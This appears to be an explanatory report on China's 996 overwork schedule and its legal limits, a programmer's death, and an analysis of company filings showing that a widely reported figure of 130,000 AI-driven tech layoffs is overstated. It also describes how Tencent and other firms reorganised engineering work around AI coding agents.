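# From 996 overwork to AI replacement in China's tech workforce

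## What was the 996 system, and what did tech workers get in return?

The 996 system is a work schedule of 9 am to 9 pm, six days a week. It became common at Chinese internet and technology companies during the 2010s, sometimes as a written rule but more often as an expectation that managers and colleagues enforced. Workers mostly put up with it because these companies offered some of the best-paid jobs in the country. By 2026 many of them were worried about AI replacing them. Chen (2026), in *For China’s tech workers, AI ‘optimisation’ sounds like ‘unemployment’*, described office workers wondering whether AI could do their jobs and whether their employers would make the switch. "Optimisation" (*youhua*) is the usual euphemism for layoffs in Chinese tech firms.

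On 8 August 2026, the Indian news agency IANS published *China's overworked tech force now faces mass AI-driven layoffs*, a summary of an article in the Sri Lankan newspaper Daily Mirror. According to that article, AI tools were rapidly replacing programmers whose careers had already damaged their health.

These tools are mostly coding agents, AI systems that plan, write, run and correct code over many steps while a person gives instructions and reviews the result. AI companies measure and bill the text a model reads and writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. An agent rereads a lot of code at every step, so it uses far more tokens than a chatbot answering a question. Employers can use token counts as a rough measure of how much their staff use AI.

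### Seventy-two hours and the law

Twelve hours a day for six days makes 72 hours a week at the workplace. The legal standard is 40. (Press reports often give 44, which is also correct in a sense. Article 36 of the National People’s Congress' *Labor Law of the People's Republic of China* (1994) allows eight hours a day and an average of 44 a week, but the State Council, China's cabinet, cut the standard week to 40 hours in 1995, in rules that China Law Library has translated.)

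The Chongqing Human Resources and Social Security Bureau's *工作时间及加班工资 (Working hours and overtime pay)* (2023) sets out the limits on overtime. Employers must consult the union and the worker before adding any. They can normally add up to one hour a day, or three in special circumstances, but no more than 36 hours a month. They must pay at least 150% of normal pay for overtime on a working day, 200% for work on a rest day unless they give time off instead, and 300% for work on a public holiday. A 996 schedule meets only one of these rules, that everyone must have at least one day off a week.

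A worker on 996 who spends two hours a day on lunch and dinner would work 60 hours a week, 20 above the standard. That is about 87 hours of overtime a month, against a legal cap of 36. Weekday overtime comes to about 43 hours, so the schedule would break the limit even without Saturdays. An employer paying the statutory overtime rates would owe 35 hours' extra wages a week on top of the basic 40, but the hours would still be unlawful because paying for overtime does not lift the cap.

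Jobs that cannot fit standard hours can be exempted. But irregular schedules require official approval, according to the Shanghai Municipal Government's *Working hours* (2023), so a company can't just declare its programmers to be on flexible time. Enforcement was weak, however. Under the labour inspection rules, an employer that exceeds the limits risks a fine of 100 to 500 yuan per affected worker (roughly $14 to $70), which is trivial next to a programmer's salary.

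### How the schedule spread, and who objected

Long hours spread as the market grew. China's mobile internet population rose from around 300 million in 2010 to 788 million in 2018, and companies competing for those users wanted to release products quickly. In *Quantity or quality?*, Yang compared the period with the Silicon Valley boom of the 1990s, when start-up staff also worked long hours until the bubble burst. Not every firm used the standard 996 schedule. ByteDance, the company behind the video app Douyin, had a "big week/small week" policy that alternated six-day and five-day weeks for its 40,000 employees. When ByteDance dropped the policy in August 2021, some staff complained because they had been paid double for the extra day.

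Organised protest came in March 2019, as growth was slowing. Anonymous developers opened a page called 996.ICU on GitHub, a website where programmers share code. The name comes from a joke that people who work 996 end up in intensive care. Contributors listed companies along with evidence of their working hours, and drafted a software licence that barred firms that broke labour law from using their code. The page collected more than 200,000 stars, GitHub's version of a bookmark, within weeks. Several Chinese browsers, including Tencent's, blocked access to it.

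Alibaba founder Jack Ma responded in April by calling the chance to work 996 a blessing and asking when people would do it if not while they were young. Richard Liu, founder of the online retailer JD.com, wrote that month that his company would not force the schedule on anyone, but that slackers were not his brothers. Both men appealed to ambition, which had some force with a workforce in its twenties but did not address the legal objection.

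On 26 August 2021, the Supreme People's Court and the Ministry of Human Resources and Social Security published ten model disputes over overtime. Employees had won all ten, according to China Briefing's *“996” is Ruled Illegal*. In the best known, a courier company had written 996 into its rules and then fired a worker who refused it. A labour arbitration commission found that the rule violated the law and ordered the company to pay 8,000 yuan, about $1,234, the South China Morning Post reported. Other cases settled points that employers had relied on. According to L&E Global's *China* (2021), a worker may refuse overtime beyond the legal maximum, a written waiver of overtime pay has no effect, and an employer can't deny that overtime took place just because the worker skipped the internal approval procedure.

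The 36-hour cap had been in the statute since 1994, but now the two national bodies responsible for labour disputes had publicly applied it to the tech industry's 996 schedule. Headlines at the time slightly overstated this by announcing that China's top court had ruled 996 illegal. The courier decision came from an arbitration commission, and the Supreme People's Court gave no judgment of its own in it. The Supreme People's Court Monitor's *The 996 typical cases* (2021) points out that such cases are edited summaries, which lower courts and arbitrators must consult but which do not bind them. White (2021), in the Financial Times, called the statement the latest blow to a sector that had until recently embraced the practice. Companies afterwards had good reason to keep 996 out of their rulebooks, but that did not necessarily mean shorter working hours.

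Fortune (2025) reported that American AI start-ups were also adopting the schedule, including Rilla, where nearly all of the 80 staff were said to work 996.

### The bargain

Pay was the largest part of what workers got in return. According to the National Bureau of Statistics, average annual pay in 2021 was about 201,500 yuan in information technology and software, compared with about 106,800 yuan across all industries. Both figures cover urban employers outside the private sector, a category that includes many large listed companies. Staff at the biggest internet firms could earn much more, including bonuses and, for some, shares.

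Part of this premium paid for longer hours. If a programmer works 60 hours a week for 1.9 times the average salary, and the average worker does 40, the programmer earns only about a quarter more per hour. This is a rough estimate, because many people in the sector never worked 996 and many outside it worked more than 40 hours. Still, it helps explain why the deal suited people in their twenties, who often wanted extra money more than free evenings.

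Tech workers also gained social position. Jobs at Tencent, Alibaba and ByteDance attracted graduates of the leading universities and offered a way into the middle class, according to a second IANS summary of Daily Mirror reporting on 17 August 2026. This route was open to many people, as China's software and information technology services industry employed 8.09 million in 2021. A young person from a poorer province would usually get a degree, a job in one of the big coastal cities, a promotion or two, and then a flat.

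Buying a flat made a 996 job harder to leave. Mortgages in Chinese cities can run for up to 30 years, and banks lend against the borrower's current salary. Someone who takes out a 30-year loan at age 30 on 996 pay is therefore counting on earning that much, or close to it, until 60. IANS describes an unnamed woman with a master's degree from a leading university who had been out of work for six months and faced a $2,400 mortgage (presumably a monthly payment) with shrinking savings. Her case is only an illustration, but anyone who borrowed on the assumption that their job would last faces the same risk.

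### The curse of 35, and the workers outside the bargain

Many tech workers did not expect the arrangement to last. The "curse of 35" is the common belief, backed by hiring practice, that Chinese tech firms avoid hiring people over about 35 or let them go. The likely reasons are that by that age an engineer costs more than a new graduate, often has children, and is less willing to stay until nine at night. There are also far fewer management posts than engineers hoping for one. Job advertisements have openly asked for applicants under 35. China's employment laws forbid discrimination on grounds including sex, ethnicity, race and religion, but do not list age. The general age limit for the national civil service exam had also long been 35, and the state raised it to 38 only in late 2025.

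Workforce ages are consistent with the belief but don't prove it. CVTE (2022), a Guangzhou maker of display electronics with more than 5,000 staff, gave their average age as about 31 in a brochure for graduate recruits. But a company that grows quickly and hires mainly from universities will have a young workforce even if it never pushes anyone out. The individual stories in the IANS summaries are also ambiguous. ByteDance laid off one worker at 35, but another lost a job at Alibaba after 22 years there, at 45, a decade past the supposed limit. The belief still shaped workers' plans. An engineer who starts at 22 and expects to be unwelcome at 35 has 13 years to earn a career's worth of money, which can make a 72-hour week seem almost reasonable.

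Many outsourced workers kept the long hours without getting the full reward. They work for a tech firm but have an employment contract with a labour-supply company, usually with lower pay and weaker protection. They often do testing, customer service, content moderation or routine programming, sometimes at desks beside the client's own engineers. Under rules from 2014, workers on loan from a supplier ("dispatched" labour) may make up no more than 10% of a company's workforce. A firm can stay under that limit by buying a service from the supplier instead of borrowing its workers, even where the daily work is much the same.

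Tech firms use outsourced workers partly to save money and partly because the arrangement is easy to get out of. When a project ends, the firm can end its contract with the supplier without dismissing anyone itself, and any severance the worker can claim comes from the supplier. Outsourced workers also do not appear in the firm's reported headcount, so its filings may not show their job losses at all.

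### The programmer who died at 32

The August IANS summary mentions an unnamed programmer who "collapsed at the age of 32 after years of gruelling hours", prompting outrage online. Judging by his age, his occupation and the public reaction, this was very probably Gao Guanghui, who died in Guangzhou on Saturday 29 November 2025.

Gao had followed almost every step of the path described above. He moved from Henan province to Guangdong at ten, and as a child sometimes collected rubbish for pocket money. He studied software, joined a Guangzhou electronics company in 2019 and was a department manager by 28. He and his wife, Yang, bought a flat, each paying half the deposit with help from relatives and friends. Yang lost her job in June 2024. 光明网's *程序员加班猝死家属诉公司丢失遗物 索赔与尊重成焦点* (2026), from the state news site Guangming Online, identifies Gao's employer as Guangzhou Shikun Electronic Technology,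 a wholly owned subsidiary of CVTE. It was not one of the internet giants that the IANS summary names just before it mentions the death.

*32岁程序员猝死 抢救时被拉入工作群 生命最后的加班* (2026), from 大象新闻 (Elephant News, an outlet in Henan), gives the most detailed account of Gao's last day. He got up early, told Yang that he felt unwell, and went to sit in the living room, intending to do some work. He fainted there. Before they left for hospital he asked her to bring his computer, and he collapsed again in the lift. A neighbour called emergency services at 8:58, and the ambulance arrived at 9:14. He reached hospital at 9:46. Staff already considered him clinically dead, but at the family's request they kept trying to revive him until 13:00. Meanwhile, someone added him to a new work chat at 10:48, and a member of the chat asked him to handle an order at 11:15. Another message, about an urgent job for Monday,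 arrived at 21:09. The senders apparently did not know what had happened.

His hours are less certain, though the evidence suggests they were long. *32岁程序员周末猝死后的200余天* (2026), by Chengdu's 红星新闻 (Red Star News), reports that in his last working week he got home between 21:38 and 22:47 each night. Messages between the couple show later nights. He was only setting off for home at 1:25 am one night in July 2025, and was nearly there at 2:16 am on another in October. Yang also checked more than 7,000 call records from seven years and found that weekend work calls had multiplied after he moved into management. She says his workload was heaviest after a transfer in 2024, when he had to cover several jobs in a short-staffed department. So "years of gruelling hours" is more her claim than an established fact. She has applied to arbitrators to obtain the company's attendance records, which would come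 closer to settling the question. In court the company pointed to leave he took in 2024 and 2025, and to six travel bonuses it had paid him.

The recorded cause of death is respiratory and cardiac arrest, which doesn't explain why his heart stopped. In February 2026 the district labour bureau ruled that the death should be "deemed" a work injury, which carries a benefit of about 1.16 million yuan. The family's lawyer told 光明网 that this category treats cases as work injuries, out of fairness to the worker, when direct causation is hard to prove, so the ruling doesn't establish that the job killed him. Yang and Gao's parents are suing for 100,000 yuan in damages to establish that the company was at fault. Yang also wants to cancel a December 2025 agreement under which the company and its union paid 450,000 yuan as "humanitarian support". The court heard the damages claim on 8 July 2026 but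 gave no verdict that day, according to 大河报's *32岁程序员加班猝死，妻子替夫维权案开庭* (2026) (Dahe Daily).

A later death in Shenzhen shows how little a work-injury ruling depends on hours worked. 九派新闻's *程序员上班打卡后在厕所猝死，深圳人社局：虽打卡，但未去工位也未工作，无法认定工伤* (2026) (Jiupai News) describes a 39-year-old programmer who died in a toilet at his workplace on 23 April 2026. His wife worked out from his car's recorder that he usually left about three hours after the normal finishing time. The city's labour bureau refused to recognise his death as a work injury. An official told her that he had clocked in but had not started work, because he had gone to the toilet on the second floor before reaching his desk on the eleventh.

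## How many jobs did the big firms cut?

Company filings do not support IANS reports from July and August 2026 that five large Chinese internet companies laid off more than 130,000 people in 18 months. About half of that number comes from Alibaba, which sold a supermarket chain and a department store chain and no longer counts their workers. Alibaba's remaining workforce has grown since then. Tencent, another of the five, had more employees in September 2025 than a year earlier. Baidu made large cuts, but most of the job losses that IANS attributed to it came before the 18 months began.

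### What IANS reported

IANS ran three reports, on 9 July, 8 August and 17 August, but all of them summarised the Daily Mirror, so they count as one source. The fullest is *China tech firms reduce workforce by 1.3 lakh amid AI transition*, from July (a lakh is 100,000). It covers five companies: Alibaba, Tencent, ByteDance, the search engine company Baidu and the food delivery company Meituan. Its opening sentence puts their combined cuts at nearly 130,000 "over the past year", but a later passage gives more than 130,000 over 18 months. IANS did not explain how the Daily Mirror had reached the total.

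The figures for individual companies do not add up to the five-company total of about 130,000. IANS reported that Alibaba's headcount had fallen from about 194,000 to 128,000 and that Baidu had cut nearly 10,000 people, which makes about 76,000. That leaves about 54,000 for Tencent, ByteDance and Meituan, for which IANS gave no separate numbers. It also mentioned about 12,000 planned cuts at JD.com, but JD.com is not one of the five, and adding it would only bring the sum to about 88,000.

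The July report also mentioned cuts of 30% to 50% in some divisions, such as travel, content and e-commerce support, but the number of jobs cut can't be calculated without knowing the size of those divisions. Its figure of 70 million Chinese jobs at high risk from AI is an estimate of possible job losses across the whole economy, not a count of people these companies dismissed.

In its 8 August report, IANS repeated the total of more than 130,000 job cuts in 18 months. It now put Alibaba's reduction at 30–40% and wrote that Baidu and JD.com had laid off thousands. Its 17 August report gave no total. Even if the 130,000 figure were right and all of those workers had been in software and IT services, they would make up about 1.6% of that industry's 8.09 million workers.

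### Alibaba and the supermarkets

Alibaba's part of the claim is the easiest to check because the company publishes its headcount every quarter. It had 128,197 employees on 31 December 2025, down from 194,320 a year earlier (Poddar, 2026, *Inside Alibaba's reset*). The fall of 66,123, or 34%, matches the July report, but it is a mistake to treat it as layoffs.

| Date | Alibaba employees | Change since previous row |
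|---|---:|---:|
| 31 March 2022 | 254,941 | |
| 31 March 2023 | 235,216 | −19,725 |
| 31 March 2024 | 204,891 | −30,325 |
| 31 December 2024 | 194,320 | −10,571 |
| 31 March 2025 | 124,320 | −70,000 |
| 30 June 2025 | 123,711 | −609 |
| 30 September 2025 | 126,661 | +2,950 |
| 31 December 2025 | 128,197 | +1,536 |
| 31 March 2026 | 131,462 | +3,265 |
| 30 June 2026 | 132,165 | +703 |

All of the 2025 decline came in the first three months, when headcount fell by exactly 70,000. It then rose by 3,877 by the end of December. This pattern fits the sale of a big subsidiary better than the steady replacement of staff with software.

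On 31 December 2024, Alibaba agreed to sell its 73.66% stake in Sun Art, which runs large supermarkets and had shops and other properties in more than 200 Chinese cities. A parent company's headcount includes its subsidiaries' staff, and Alibaba told investors that Sun Art would stop being a subsidiary once the sale was complete. Alibaba's headcount for that day therefore still included Sun Art's workers, but the count three months later did not. The change in Alibaba's headcount between December 2024 and December 2025 thus includes the full effect of the sale.

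Alibaba sold the department store chain Intime at around the same time. It recorded losses on both sales in the March quarter of 2025, the same quarter that the 70,000 people dropped out of its headcount.

How many of the 70,000 worked for the two chains? Alibaba's quarterly results give only a total for the group, but a rough estimate is possible. In the nine months before the sale, headcount fell by about 3,500 a quarter. If that had continued, the sales would account for some 66,500 of the 70,000, or 95%. This could be off in either direction. Some of the earlier decline may have been at Sun Art itself, and hiring elsewhere in the group would have hidden part of what the sale removed. Alibaba's annual report did attribute the year's decline mainly to the supermarket sale, partly offset by new hires, according to Xu and Zhang (2025), in *China’s Tech Giants Spook a Generation of Workers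 With Job Cuts*. (They call the chain Gaoxin Retail, from Sun Art's Chinese name.)

Selling a company's shares does not dismiss its workers. Sun Art's cashiers, for example, kept the same employer after the sale, under a new owner. Some of these workers may have lost their jobs since, but Alibaba's headcount could not show that. They were also mostly shop staff, not the overworked programmers in the August report.

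Alibaba's workforce kept growing in 2026, reaching 132,165 on 30 June, which was 7,845 more than in March 2025, just after the sale. The extra employees could be engineers, shop workers or both. Product development costs were 50% higher in the June quarter than a year before, which Alibaba attributed partly to research and development staff and technology infrastructure. But its rapid delivery business, which includes the Freshippo grocery chain, was also expanding quickly.

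Alibaba's headcount had already fallen by 60,621 between March 2022 and December 2024, before the 18 months in question began. The supermarkets were part of the group throughout that period, so their sale can't explain the decline. It probably includes many thousands of people whom Alibaba dismissed or did not replace.

In the longer series, Alibaba's headcount fell by 130,621 from March 2022 to March 2025, which may be the source of the 130,000 ("more than 1.3 lakh"). If so, someone misreported one company's three-year decline, more than half of it from the sale of shops, as layoffs at five companies over 18 months. This is a guess, and the match could be a coincidence, but the figure for Baidu was wrong in a similar way.

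### Baidu's cuts, old and new

Baidu had 35,900 employees at the end of 2024, 21.1% below its 2021 peak, according to Xu and Zhang. That puts the peak at about 45,500 and the fall at about 9,600, which is almost certainly the "nearly 10,000" in the July report. The decline is real and isn't explained by a supermarket chain, but it took three years and ended before the 18 months began.

The Portugal News (2026) reported that Baidu's workforce shrank by nearly 7% in 2025. On a base of 35,900, that is around 2,500 people, a quarter of the figure IANS attributed to the company.

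Baidu started a big round of layoffs near the end of 2025. Employees told Caixin, a Chinese business news group, that the company was cutting between 10% and 25% of staff in various business lines and nearly 30% in some departments. Caixin's *Baidu Initiates Largest Layoffs in Years* (2025) described the layoffs as the company's biggest contraction in recent years. If the 10–25% range applied to the entire company, roughly 3,600 to 9,000 people would lose their jobs, which is more than Baidu's headcount fell in the whole of 2025.

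Both sets of figures could still be right. The range covered only the business lines that Baidu was cutting, and others may have lost nobody. Baidu also hired people during the year, which would have offset some of the departures. The layoffs began in late November, and Asia Times reported that affected staff had to hand over their work before the end of December. Some of them may still have been on the payroll on 31 December, so their departure would only show in the 2026 count. The figure of 2,500 is therefore reasonable for the net decline in 2025, but it could understate the number of people laid off in that round by several thousand.

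These layoffs at Baidu are the best documented at any of the five companies. Several employees described them to reporters at the time, and reports of severance pay above the legal minimum suggest that Baidu was formally ending contracts.

### Tencent, ByteDance and Meituan

Tencent's headcount, by contrast, grew by 6,253, or nearly 6%, in the year to 30 September 2025. Song reports in *Tencent's profit jumps nearly 20% in Q3* that it rose from 108,823 to 115,076. The company's total pay bill for the quarter also rose, from 29.6 billion to 32.4 billion yuan.

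Tencent's workforce fell by about 3,000 in 2023, to 105,417, then recovered to 110,558 by the end of 2024. The September 2025 figure covers only the first half of the 18 months, so Tencent could still have made cuts in 2026. But it would have had to lose 4,518 people just to return to its size at the start of the period.

The July report quoted the Daily Mirror as saying this round of layoffs was unsettling because it came "even as profits grow". Tencent's profit grew by 19% in the third quarter of 2025, but its staff grew too. Alibaba contributed most to the total, and its net income in the last quarter of 2025 was about a third of its level a year earlier.

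There is much less evidence on ByteDance and Meituan. ByteDance is privately owned and does not publish the regular filings required of a listed company. The IANS reports mention two people it laid off, aged 26 and 35, and Caixin interviewed a woman who lost an operations job there when the company closed her project. These cases do not show how many jobs ByteDance cut. The IANS reports include Meituan in their list but give no further information about it.

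### JD.com's 12,000

The JD.com figure is probably seven years old. The Information's *Deep Cuts Planned at China's JD.com*, published in April 2019, reported that the retailer could cut up to 8% of its workforce of more than 150,000, or over 12,000 jobs. Its source was a group of investors in the company. *Why Some of China's Hottest Tech Companies Are Cooling Off* (Chandler, 2019) repeated the number on 10 April.

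The July report said JD.com was "planning about 12,000 job cuts" but gave no date or source for the plan. Someone probably found an old story online and took it for a new one. JD.com could have drawn up a new plan in 2026 involving the same number of people, but that seems much less likely. A month later, IANS listed JD.com among the companies that "had laid off thousands of employees", reporting the planned cuts as if they had already happened.

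The Information reported in its 2019 article that the layoffs might halve some teams, although the overall cut would be 8% at most. Large cuts in particular departments, like the 30% to 50% in the July report, can easily accompany a much smaller reduction across the company.

### Adding up the five firms

In the 18 months to June 2026, Alibaba's headcount fell by 62,155, almost entirely because it sold the two chains. Without the chains, its headcount probably rose by a few thousand. Tencent gained about 4,500 people between December 2024 and September 2025, and Baidu lost about 2,500 during 2025. On these figures, excluding the chains' staff, the three companies together employed slightly more people at the end than at the beginning, though the periods don't match exactly and Baidu's total for 2026 could turn out much lower.

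Even if the supermarket staff are counted as laid off, ByteDance and Meituan would have had to cut about 65,000 jobs between them for the total to reach 130,000, and more once Tencent's growth is included. A cut of 65,000 is equal to more than half of Tencent's workforce. The three reports contain no evidence of cuts on that scale.

The figures IANS gave for Alibaba and Baidu are changes in headcount, and IANS did not describe any count of everyone the companies dismissed. One could still defend the 130,000 as such a count, because headcounts also reflect hiring and so can't prove that dismissals were few. For example, a company with 100,000 employees that dismisses 10,000 and hires 12,000 will report an increase of 2,000.

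The directly documented layoffs total thousands of people, mainly at Baidu. Others were far smaller, such as the computer maker Lenovo's closure of software teams in Shanghai and three other cities in December 2025, which Asia Times called a mass layoff and which affected about 270 people. There were surely many more similar cuts across the industry, and they could add up to a large number, but nobody has published a reliable total.

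### How the figure spread

Alibaba published its results on 19 March 2026. The next day, the headline of Poddar's article paired "34% job cuts" with an "AI gamble", although its summary also listed the exit from Sun Art and Intime. Yahoo Finance ran a similar story and then corrected it. The updated version, *Alibaba Headcount Falls After Sun Art Exit In 2025*, opens with a note that the sale of the Sun Art supermarkets mainly caused the decline. In May, The Portugal News wrote that Alibaba had reduced its staff by about a third, and linked this to companies moving resources into AI.

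The claim also appears in the AI incident monitor, a database of news reports of harm involving AI run by the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries. An entry dated 6 July, OECD's *Mass Layoffs in China's Tech Sector Due to AI Adoption*, lists the same five companies in the same order as the July IANS report and gives the same figure of 130,000 jobs over 18 months. The entry is three days older than the IANS report, so both probably draw on the same article, perhaps the Daily Mirror's.

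An AI system wrote the summary and the reasoning below it, and the page labels both as AI-generated. The reasoning classifies the layoffs as an "AI incident" on the grounds that they were "a direct consequence of AI adoption". The July IANS report opened more cautiously, giving corporate restructuring as a reason alongside AI. The monitor carries a disclaimer that its content does not represent the OECD's official views. Still, readers will probably take the number more seriously on an OECD website than in a newspaper, and may not realise that it could have been published without anyone at the OECD checking it.

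IANS is a news agency, so other outlets reprint its stories. The newspaper Telangana Today and the website Prokerala both carried its July report the day it came out, and Prokerala also ran the August one. A search for the figure now turns up several apparently separate sources, including an international organisation, but they do not independently confirm it.

### What headcount leaves out

The filings are much better evidence than the press reports, but they too are incomplete. A headcount is a single number for a whole company, so it does not show whether a programmer was dismissed, resigned or retired, and new staff in one department can hide losses in another.

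Headcount also gives little information about quiet layoffs, in which a company shrinks its workforce without an announcement by letting contracts run out, leaving vacancies unfilled and making small cuts. Departures reduce the company's headcount, but the people it would otherwise have hired are never counted. Xu and Zhang interviewed a 32-year-old laid off by a big tech firm in 2025. Over the next five months, three employers made him verbal job offers and then withdrew them, with almost the same explanation about a change in hiring plans. None of these lost jobs would have shown up in a company's figures.

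The largest omission is outsourced workers. Caixin's *Outsourced Staff at China’s Tech Giants Face ‘Soft Dismissal’* (2025) describes how Li Qing, who worked at Alibaba through an outsourcing agency, learned in April 2025 that her team was being reduced and that she had to leave her project. Alibaba sent her back to the agency for "standby duty", which contract staff call benching. In theory the agency could find her another project, but several workers told Caixin that they had nothing to do and received only a minimal basic salary, which pressured them to resign. An employee who resigns usually gets no severance.

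Outsourcing can make headcount figures overstate or understate job losses. Caixin found that the big tech firms were relying more on outsourced staff as they cut their own. When a company replaces an employee with a contract worker, its headcount falls by one even though someone is still doing the work. If it later sends the contract worker back to the agency, that person loses their work but the headcount stays the same. The 2022–2024 decline at Alibaba may therefore overstate how much work disappeared, while the growth since March 2025 may hide losses among people like Li.

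## How did firms reorganise engineering work around AI?

Tang Daosheng, who runs Tencent's cloud business, said on 5 June 2026 that AI had generated most of the company's code that year. He said engineers guide and correct what the AI writes, and may spend more of their time on system design (证券时报 [Securities Times], *腾讯高管称工程师们不再写代码，大部分由AI生成*). Other firms have published less about their use of AI coding tools, and some managers still forbid them.

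Companies handed whole stages of projects to AI agents and began to expect non-programmers to code. Some ranked staff by how many tokens they used, and some told employees to write instructions for their jobs that an agent could follow. Teams get more done as a result, but ordinary teams fall far short of the hundredfold gain in the August IANS report.

### Coding tools and the OpenClaw wave

Four of the big internet companies have their own coding tools: Tencent's CodeBuddy, Alibaba's Qoder, ByteDance's Trae and Baidu's Comate. Early coding assistants mostly suggested the next few lines or answered questions in a side window. Agents came later, and Tencent added one called Craft to CodeBuddy in April 2025, according to Yicai Global's *China’s Tencent Mulls Workflow Changes As 85% of Its Programmers Use CodeBuddy*.

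Alibaba's Qoder leads the market with a 47.6% share, according to a July 2026 report by the research firm IDC, which 钛媒体's *阿里距离AI Coding两连冠只差5个月* (TMTPost) summarised. CodeGeeX, from the AI company Zhipu, had 11.5% and SenseTime's Raccoon had 10.5%. CodeBuddy came fourth with 6.9% and Comate fifth with 6.0%, so Trae was outside the top five. These shares are a poor guide to which tools engineers use inside the companies. Tencent's engineers, for example, use CodeBuddy heavily despite its small share. Many Chinese programmers also use American agents, mainly Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex.

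In January 2026, OpenClaw became popular. It is an open-source agent that people can run on their own computers and use for almost any office task, not only programming. The Information reported that Shuyu Zhang, a product manager at Tencent, soon came up with QClaw, a version that installs with one click and accepts instructions through the messaging app WeChat. Chinese users nicknamed the agent "the lobster" and talked about raising it like a pet.

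Some tech workers took AI agents very seriously. *Chinese Programmers' "AI Split Personality"* (Sun, 2026) describes a senior back-end engineer (pseudonym Liu Hao) who gave his agent more than 600 parallel tasks in the month after the Chinese New Year. He ended up with over 100 skills (written instructions for particular jobs) and a token bill above 10,000 yuan a month. Mars, who works in tech at a business software company, wore out an old laptop's battery running OpenClaw and then bought a new computer for it, though he mostly uses OpenClaw to chat.

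Tencent launched its own office agent, WorkBuddy, in March. By November it had more than 10 million daily users and was processing over 100 trillion tokens a day, according to *小微日活3000万* (卫夕指北, 2026), a commentary on Tencent's earnings call. That is around 10 million tokens per user per day, far more than anyone could read, so most of it is presumably material that agents process before producing a result.

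### What the companies' figures measure

Tencent publishes the most about its own engineers. Its October 2025 research and development report, which 证券时报 summarised, gives figures for the whole company and for individual products. Tencent Cloud released more figures for the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2026. The public figures for Alibaba Cloud and Baidu are older, and Sun gives none for ByteDance.

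| Date | Company | Engineers using AI tools | Share of code from AI | Claimed gain | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | Tencent | 85% | | Coding time down 40% | Yicai Global |
| May 2025 | Alibaba Cloud | | Nearly 40% | | Sun |
| June 2025 | Baidu | | 43% | | Sun |
| October 2025 | Tencent | Over 90% | 50% of new code | Completed requests up 25% | 证券时报 |
| January 2026 | Tencent | More than 12,000 | Over half of new code | Coding time down more than 40% | Tencent Cloud |
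| February 2026 | Tencent | 50% | 50% of new code | | Sun |
| June 2026 | Tencent | | "Most" | | 证券时报 |

Tencent's user numbers seem inconsistent. If 12,000 engineers are more than 90% of the total, Tencent has at most about 13,300 engineers, which seems low for a technology company with 115,000 employees. The share of developers using AI is also very unlikely to have dropped from over 90% to 50% in four months. The company was probably counting different things, such as everyone who had tried CodeBuddy in one case and regular users in the other.

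The share of code is also less informative than it looks. Tencent's 50% refers to new code that engineers produced with AI assistance, which could range from a finished feature to the second half of a line an engineer had started. It counts lines, and more lines are not necessarily better. If a programmer writes the same 100 lines as before and an agent adds 100 unnecessary ones, the AI share is 50% even though the program does no more than it did before.

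A 40% cut in coding time is closer to what an employer cares about, but programmers also spend time in meetings, reading other people's code and working out what a customer wants. Someone who codes for three hours of an eight-hour day would save about 70 minutes, or 15% of the day.

The number of completed requests is the best of Tencent's measures. The company completed about 16,000 a day in 2025, 25% more than the year before, and the average request took 12 hours less. Headcount grew by almost 6% over roughly the same period, so the increase in completed requests per employee was closer to 18%. This is only a rough estimate of what AI contributed, because Tencent was also automating other parts of its development system and teams may have split their work into smaller requests.

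Tencent Cloud reported 31.5% fewer bugs per thousand lines of code, with CodeBuddy supplying 65% of its new code. This may be an improvement, but if AI leads a team to write 46% more code, the total number of bugs stays the same.

Company-wide averages also hide large differences between teams. An employee at one big firm that had publicly embraced AI told Sun that his team had never been told to use it more, and that management had put "almost a blanket ban" on outside coding tools for fear of leaking code. Another programmer suspected the announcements were mostly meant to help the brand. A manager with over ten years at his company forbids his team to use AI for coding because he thinks the resulting code reads as if five people had written it.

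### One feature, from request to release

A food delivery company might want to add a small feature that lets friends split a bill. In the traditional process, a product manager writes a description of what the feature should do and discusses it with the engineers. A front-end engineer builds the screens that customers see, and a back-end engineer writes the server code that calculates each person's share and collects the payments. A tester looks for ways to break the feature, and another engineer reviews the code. The team then merges the code into the main program and releases it. Much of the time is spent waiting, because each person has other work to finish before starting their step.

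Chat assistants made some of these steps faster but did not change their sequence. *AI队友正在进入公司，腾讯云想重构下一代研发工作流* (陈, 2026) describes a routine familiar to many programmers. When an error appears, the programmer copies the log into an assistant, waits for an explanation, and pastes the suggested fix back. If the fix doesn't work, the programmer repeats the process. The AI does the analysis, but the programmer still has to move text between two windows, which can take an afternoon.

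In July 2026 Tencent released CodeBuddy NPC, an agent that works inside the system where a team keeps and tests its code. "NPC" is the video-game term for a character that no player controls. According to IT168's *腾讯云发布 CodeBuddy NPC* (2026), a developer gives the agent a goal, and it reads the existing code and its history, makes a plan, writes the changes and submits them for automatic checks. When a check fails, the agent reads the error, corrects the code and tries again, until it has a version for a person to accept or reject.

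For the bill-splitting feature, the agent could write the screens, the server code and the tests. A company can also set up a product agent, a technical lead, a developer and a tester, all of them agents that work in parallel and follow procedures the company has written. In Tencent's description, people still set goals, make decisions and check results. For example, someone has to decide who pays the leftover cent when three people split 100 yuan, what happens if one friend never pays, and whether the feature is good enough to release.

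Agents use many tokens partly because they send the same basic instructions and tool descriptions with every call to the AI model, and one task usually takes many calls. Tencent cut the tokens in the first call from more than 20,000 to about 2,000, which would save around 540,000 tokens over a task with 30 calls. Developers can also give simple jobs to a cheap model and reserve a stronger one for difficult work.

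This is a vendor's account of its own product, and other evidence suggests that people still do more of the work than it implies. In Tencent's 2025 report, AI was used in 94% of code reviews but directly identified only 28% of the problems found. According to a February 2026 Anthropic report that Sun cites, developers used AI in about 60% of their work but could fully delegate only 0–20% of their tasks. Both reports predate the strongest current agents, so the delegated share is probably higher now.

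A game is harder to hand over to AI than a payment screen, and a firm that automates one stage of development almost completely may still need people for the rest. In November 2026 Tencent's management said that AI could not yet support the whole process of developing a game (张, 2026, *腾讯游戏第三季度收入665亿元、国际游戏收入同比下滑9%*). A year earlier the company had put the automation rate for its game artwork at 95%.

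Some engineers object to the quality of AI-written code. Tian Ming (a pseudonym), who works at the same company as Liu Hao, accepts that AI can write a simple feature. But he told Sun that it neglects structure and future growth, which makes the program harder to repair and extend. He thinks getting well-organised code from it takes so much effort and so many tokens that he might as well write the code himself.

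His objection matters more when engineers become supervisors, because a supervisor has to notice a bad design before the company builds on it. In a randomised trial that Anthropic published in January 2026, programmers learned a new software library with or without AI help. Those with AI scored 17% lower on average, and those who relied on it most did worst. This suggests that juniors who start by supervising agents may be slow to acquire the knowledge that supervision requires. The trial doesn't show that experienced engineers forget what they know, because it only tested people learning something unfamiliar.

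### Roles that overlap

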